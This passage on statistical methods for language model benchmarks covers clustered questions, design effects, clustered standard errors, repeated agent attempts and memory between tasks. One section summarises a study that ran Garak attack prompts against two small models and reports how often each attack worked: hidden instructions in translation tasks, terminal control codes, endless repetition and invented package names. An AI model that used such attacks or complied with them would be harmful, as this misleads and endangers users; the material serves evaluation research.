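The binomial distribution assumes that answers within a subdomain are conditionally independent, which means that once the subdomain's accuracy θ is known, the result on one question doesn't help predict the result on another. RACE-H questions can violate this assumption because many share a passage. According to Miller, the benchmark's 3,498 questions cover 1,045 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. More questions therefore improve an estimate only as far as each adds new information.

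Independence of answers within a subdomain is a separate assumption from independence between domains. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, the accuracies for Python and C++ can be correlated even if the answers, given those accuracies, are independent draws. Items can also vary widely in difficulty without violating the assumption. If evaluators draw items independently and the model answers each one once, the number of right answers is still binomial. The assumption fails when answers come in related groups.

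| Source of dependence | What the answers share | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate questions | Wording, or the fact they test | Group of duplicates |
| Shared passages | A text or code base | Passage |
| Repeated attempts | The item itself | Item |
| Memory between tasks | Earlier conversation or stored notes | Session |

A subdomain effect does not account for the dependence between duplicate questions, because it shifts the accuracy of the whole subdomain, while duplicates resemble each other more than they resemble the other items. If a contract law subdomain includes ten rewordings of one question, a language model will probably get all ten right or all ten wrong, but the binomial distribution counts ten right answers as ten independent successes. Item effects shared across language models do not account for this dependence either, because the crossed model treats each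 duplicate as an independent draw from the population of items.

### The design effect

The loss of information depends on the size of the groups, or clusters, and on the correlation ρ between two answers from the same cluster. Suppose n answers fall into clusters of m. Each answer has variance σ² = θ(1−θ), and two answers from the same cluster have covariance ρσ². There are n variances and n(m−1) covariances, because each answer shares its cluster with m−1 others. The variance of the average is therefore

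(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(m−1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m−1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (m−1)ρ the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry as much information.

If 200 questions come in clusters of 10 with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is 54. At an accuracy of 0.7, this clustering raises the standard error from 0.032 to 0.062. The table gives the effective sample size of 200 questions for other clusters.

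| Questions per cluster | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 182 | 154 | 100 |
| 5 | 143 | 91 | 40 |
| 10 | 105 | 54 | 20 |
| 50 | 34 | 13 | 4 |

Writing more questions about the same passages soon adds little information. With 20 passages and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size stays below 20/0.3, or about 67, however many questions each passage has. With ten questions per passage, doubling the passages to 40 raises it from 54 to 108.

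For right-or-wrong answers, ρ is the variance of accuracy between clusters divided by θ(1−θ). At an average accuracy of 70%, ρ = 0.3 means that accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across passages. If the cluster accuracies follow a beta distribution with strength ν, then ρ = 1/(ν+1).

### How hidden clusters weaken pooling

Ignoring the clusters in a hierarchical model makes the intervals too narrow and also inflates the estimate of τ, the standard deviation of true accuracy across subdomains. Suppose many subdomains each have 200 questions in clusters of 10, with ρ = 0.3, and all have a true accuracy of 70%. Their scores will have a standard deviation of 6.2 points. An analyst who treats the questions as independent expects only 3.2 points of sampling error and attributes the rest to real differences between subdomains. The moment estimate of τ is then √(6.2² − 3.2²),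 or 5.3 points, although the true value is zero.

With this estimate, each subdomain's own score gets a weight of 73%, so partial pooling leaves almost three quarters of the chance differences it should have removed. The distortion is smaller when subdomains really differ. If τ is 10 points, the weight is 92% instead of the correct 72%.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller proposed an early remedy for language model evaluations, borrowed from the social sciences. The clustered standard error adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the ordinary variance:

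SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score on question i of cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all scores. If a model tends to do well on all questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. The clusters can have different sizes, and the analyst doesn't need to know ρ.

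Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The effective sample sizes in the last column follow from the squared ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | 710 |
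| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 2,890 |

These figures give a ρ of about 0.28 for MGSM, close to the value in the example above, but only about 0.09 for RACE-H, so questions that share a passage are not always strongly dependent. HiBayES treats the RACE-H questions as independent, which makes its intervals for them about 10% too narrow if its two models resemble Miller's. On DROP, an interval that assumes independence would be a third as wide as it should be. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading comprehension are probably too narrow.

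To compare two models, Miller applies the clustered formula to the difference between their scores on each question. A passage that is equally hard for both models then adds little to the standard error. One model's tendency to do relatively better on some passages than on others still contributes to it.

### When there are only a few passages

The clustered standard error formula estimates the correlation within clusters from the data, which is hard with few clusters. Suppose a model answers 14 of 20 questions correctly, with five questions on each of four passages. The ordinary standard error is 10 points. If the model got 5, 5, 4 and 0 questions right on the four passages, the clustered standard error is 21 points. If it got 4, 4, 3 and 3 right, the clustered standard error is 5 points, which would mean that answers about the same passage are less alike than answers about different passages,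 but the even split is probably due to chance.

The formula also tends to underestimate the standard error. With k clusters of equal size, its variance estimate averages (k−1)/k of the true variance. The usual multiplier of 1.96 also makes the interval too narrow, because it does not account for uncertainty in the standard error. If the passage averages are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy about 93% of the time with 20 passages and 85% with five.

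Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations with both independent and clustered questions. With independent questions, ordinary intervals and those from the bootstrap, which resamples the data, were too narrow.

1. Draw a model's overall accuracy θ from a uniform distribution and a strength d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution.
2. Draw the accuracy on each passage from Beta(dθ, d(1−θ)).
3. Draw right and wrong answers for each passage at that accuracy.
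4. Calculate intervals for θ by several methods and count how often they contain the true value.

Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each passage had correct coverage at every sample size. It is the beta-binomial model from the opening section, with passages in place of subdomains and d in place of ν. Ordinary and clustered standard errors both gave incorrect coverage in small samples.

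The result somewhat overstates the advantage of the Bayesian method because the method again used the same priors as the simulation. The simulated dependence was also strong, with ρ = 1/(d+1) above 0.3 in about 90% of the simulated benchmarks. Miller's data suggest lower values for MGSM and RACE-H. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for small clustered samples, but they did not try the Wilson interval with the effective sample size in place of n, which is a simple candidate.

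An analyst who already uses a hierarchical logistic model can add passage effects as a level below the subdomains. The subdomain's accuracy is then an average over passages, which differs from the accuracy on a typical passage. For example, if accuracy on a typical passage is 70% and passage effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the average accuracy is only about 65%, so reporting the typical passage's accuracy would overstate the score by about five points.

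### Repeated attempts at the same task

Repeated attempts at the same question also form a cluster. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across questions. The correlation between two attempts at one question is then (1/12)/(1/12 + 1/6), or 1/3. If the model attempts 20 questions ten times each, the design effect is 4, so the 200 answers estimate accuracy only as precisely as 50 independent answers would. Miller therefore advises averaging the attempts at each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages.

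Attempts at the same agent task can be much more alike, as the all-or-nothing results on most GAIA tasks showed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1,565 of the 11,650 attempts that Luettgau and colleagues analysed, an average of nine to ten at each of the 165 tasks. If its attempts at a task always had the same result, they would provide only as much information as 165 independent answers. At 50% accuracy, the standard error would be 3.9 percentage points, three times the 1.3 points that an analyst would get by treating every attempt as independent.

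When attempts at the same task are highly correlated, more attempts per task add little information. With 165 tasks and a within-task correlation of ρ = 0.9, increasing the attempts per task from two to ten raises the effective sample size only from 174 to 181.

A beta-binomial model fitted these attempts best. It uses a regression to predict a success rate from the language model, the task, its difficulty level and the reasoning effort, then draws the actual rate for each combination from a beta distribution around that prediction. The binomial version uses the predicted rate itself. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial model for agent evaluations.

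They attribute the better fit to the binomial version not estimating a separate success probability for each task. But that version's equation includes a task effect, so it allows some tasks to be harder than others for every model. Unlike the model×task effects of Hardy and colleagues, it cannot represent one model always solving a task that a similarly capable model always fails.

The beta-binomial version only partly represents this pattern. It draws the extra variation separately for each combination, so if o1 is unusually weak on one task, its low-effort and high-effort attempts at that task still get independent deviations. Adding a model×task effect would make those deviations correlated.

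### Finding near-duplicates from their wording

Evaluators usually know which questions share a passage, but few benchmarks label near-duplicates. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton et al., 2026) uses text embeddings to look for them. It first uses the Hopkins statistic to measure how strongly the questions cluster in 15 benchmarks and benchmark categories.

1. Sample some questions and add up the distances from each one to its nearest neighbour. Call the total W.
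2. Scatter the same number of random points over the same space and add up the distances from each point to the nearest question. Call the total U.
3. Calculate U/(U+W). Randomly scattered questions give about 0.5, and tight clusters give a value near 1.

The results ranged from 0.61 for the copyright requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to 0.90 for world history in MMLU. The result was 0.71 for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 0.64 for the coding benchmark HumanEval.

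These values are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random points mostly land far from any real text, which probably raises the statistic above 0.5 even for a varied set of questions. The statistic was also lowest for the copyright requests, although Llewellyn and colleagues describe these as forming well-separated groups. Finally, similar wording matters only if the model's results are similar too.

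Their statistical model uses the results as well as the wording.

1. Draw the number of clusters, S, from a prior that expects about half as many clusters as prompts.
2. Sort the prompts into S clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Give each cluster a single success rate with a uniform prior, and update it with every attempt at the cluster's prompts.
4. Average the cluster rates, with the same weight for each cluster.
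5. Repeat this 10,000 times, giving more weight to values of S that make the observed results more probable.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses. They ran each prompt 25 times on two small, older models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, and counted how often the attack worked. They then predicted the success rates of held-out prompts. The table shows how much clustering reduced the prediction error compared with using one rate for all prompts.

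| Type of attack | Prompts | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting terminal control codes | 58 | 73% | 41% |
| Asking for endless repetition | 36 | 37% | 28% |
| Hiding instructions in a translation task | 64 | 4% | 20% |
| Eliciting invented JavaScript packages | 64 | 25% | 21% |

Prompts with similar wording tended to have similar success rates. Hand-labelled clusters gave lower errors in six of the eight comparisons, but higher errors for the control codes. The results may not carry over to larger models, which may be less sensitive to wording.

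According to Llewellyn and colleagues, ordinary methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Part of that range is close to the prior, which for 64 prompts puts 95% probability on a factor between about 1.5 and 2.9, although the results changed little under other broad priors. The calculation also counts each cluster as one independent prompt, which is correct only if ρ is 1. ρ may be close to 1 for success rates averaged over 25 attempts, but in an ordinary benchmark with one attempt per question, this method would underestimate the number of independent questions. The 200 questions in the earlier example are equivalent to 54 independent questions, whereas counting clusters would give 20.

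### Pooling within clusters but not across them

The method of Llewellyn and colleagues combines complete pooling with no pooling. It assigns one success rate to all prompts in a cluster and estimates each cluster's rate separately. Its uniform prior noticeably biases estimates upward when successes are rare. The invented-package attacks worked about 4% of the time, or once in 25 attempts. For a prompt with one success in 25, the uniform prior gives an estimate of (1+1)/(25+2), or 7%. When Llewellyn and colleagues put every prompt in its own cluster, they also estimated an overall rate of 7% for both models. Partial pooling would reduce this bias by estimating a shared prior for the clusters from the data.

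The intervals are a more serious problem. Correcting for positive dependence should normally widen them, but in all eight comparisons the clustered intervals are narrower than the ordinary ones. For the control codes on Mamba, the ordinary interval runs from 22% to 40% and the clustered one from 24% to 28%. This is probably because the method averages the rates of the clusters in the benchmark, which can be estimated precisely with 25 attempts per prompt. It leaves out the uncertainty about which clusters the benchmark's designers happened to include. Bowyer and colleagues' model includes that uncertainty because it draws the cluster accuracies from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution's mean.

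The choice of clusters can also change the estimates more than the narrow intervals suggest. With hand-labelled clusters, Mamba's estimated rate is 20%, outside the 24% to 28% interval from the embedding clusters. Mamba also appears more resistant to this attack than Pythia with the hand-labelled clusters (20% against 23%), but slightly less resistant with the embedding clusters (26% against 24%). The cross-validation doesn't show which estimate is right, because it tests predictions for single prompts, not the overall rate.

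### Equal weights answer a different question

Part of this disagreement comes from giving each cluster the same weight. Suppose a subdomain has ten rewordings of one question, all of which the model answers correctly, and ten unrelated questions, five of which it answers correctly. The model answers 15 of the 20 questions correctly, or 75%. If the rewordings form one cluster and each unrelated question forms its own, weighting the 11 clusters equally gives a score of 6 out of 11, or 55%.

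A clustered standard error leaves the score at 75% and changes only its uncertainty. A hierarchical model with a shared distribution of cluster accuracies gives a compromise score by weighting each cluster of m questions roughly in proportion to its effective sample size, m/(1 + (m−1)ρ). With ρ = 0.3, the ten rewordings count as 2.7 questions, and the score is 61%.

The right weights depend on why the benchmark contains ten versions, which embeddings can't show. If the versions came from a template, their number is arbitrary and equal weights remove its influence. If users ask that question ten times as often as any other, the operational profile justifies the larger weight, and equal weights would understate the accuracy that users experience.

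### Memory carried from one task to the next

Most benchmarks start a new session for each task, so earlier tasks cannot affect later ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit HIP-LLM to this situation, but they also tested how robust it is to memory. They asked a language model 300 BoolQ questions in one session and included the whole conversation in every request. By the 299th question, the history was about 201 kilobytes. They used its size as a stand-in for the strength of dependence and did not report a correlation between answers.

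Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues then recalculated HIP-LLM's estimates with the BoolQ accuracy set to 0.915 for independent tasks, and to 0.940 and 0.945 for increasing amounts of memory. The estimates for BoolQ, for reasoning and for the whole model rose smoothly. They conclude that the method's results remain stable when memory makes tasks dependent.

The calculation tests a shift in the mean but not how dependence affects uncertainty, because HIP-LLM still treats the 300 answers as independent. The standard error falls from 1.6 points to 1.3 because binomial variance is smaller at an accuracy of 94.5% than at 91.5%.

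A test of dependence would keep accuracy at 91.5% but make the answers correlated. If each result has a correlation r with the one before it, and the correlation fades geometrically over later tasks, the effective sample size is about n(1−r)/(1+r).

| Correlation between successive results | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 162 | 2.2 points |
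| 0.6 | 75 | 3.2 points |

Memory could also change mean accuracy, since earlier answers might help or distract the model. Scores from fresh sessions would then be biased estimates of accuracy in long sessions, and wider intervals would not remove the bias.

Dependence has a larger effect on another quantity that HIP-LLM predicts, the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure. If tasks are independent and accuracy is θ, this probability is θⁿ, so at 95% accuracy the chance of 20 successes in a row is 36%. If successive results have a correlation of 0.5, a success follows a success with probability 0.975, and the chance of 20 in a row rises to 0.95 × 0.975¹⁹, or 59%. Average accuracy is the same, but failures cluster. After one failure, the next task fails more than half the time, which could matter a lot to someone relying on the agent to recover.

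### Evaluating agents with memory

For agents that carry memory between tasks, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest treating a whole interaction as the unit of analysis and using a hidden Markov model. An agent might be in a good state when it understands a project correctly, or in a bad state after it stores a false assumption in its notes. Each state has its own success rate, and the agent may move between states after each task. The model estimates the success rates and the probabilities of moving between states from the sequence of successes and failures. Software reliability researchers have long used related Markov models for tests that affect each other.

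Such a model needs many sessions. A single session of 300 tasks can show how results follow one another, but it is only one cluster, so it contains no information about how much sessions differ. With 30 sessions of ten tasks each, an evaluator could start with a simpler model:

logit(p) = agent + item + session + position

The session effect covers anything that helps or harms all tasks in a session. The position effect shows whether the agent improves or worsens as its memory grows. The evaluator should randomise the task order, since otherwise a decline might only mean that the harder tasks came last. If two results from the same session have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 results carry about as much information as 107 independent ones.

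The test sessions should also be about as long as those in actual use, because accuracy on the fifth task may be a poor predictor of accuracy on the fiftieth. Some agents keep their memory indefinitely and so have no separate sessions. For these agents, an evaluator can start several copies with empty memories, give each a different sequence of tasks, and treat each copy's history as one cluster.
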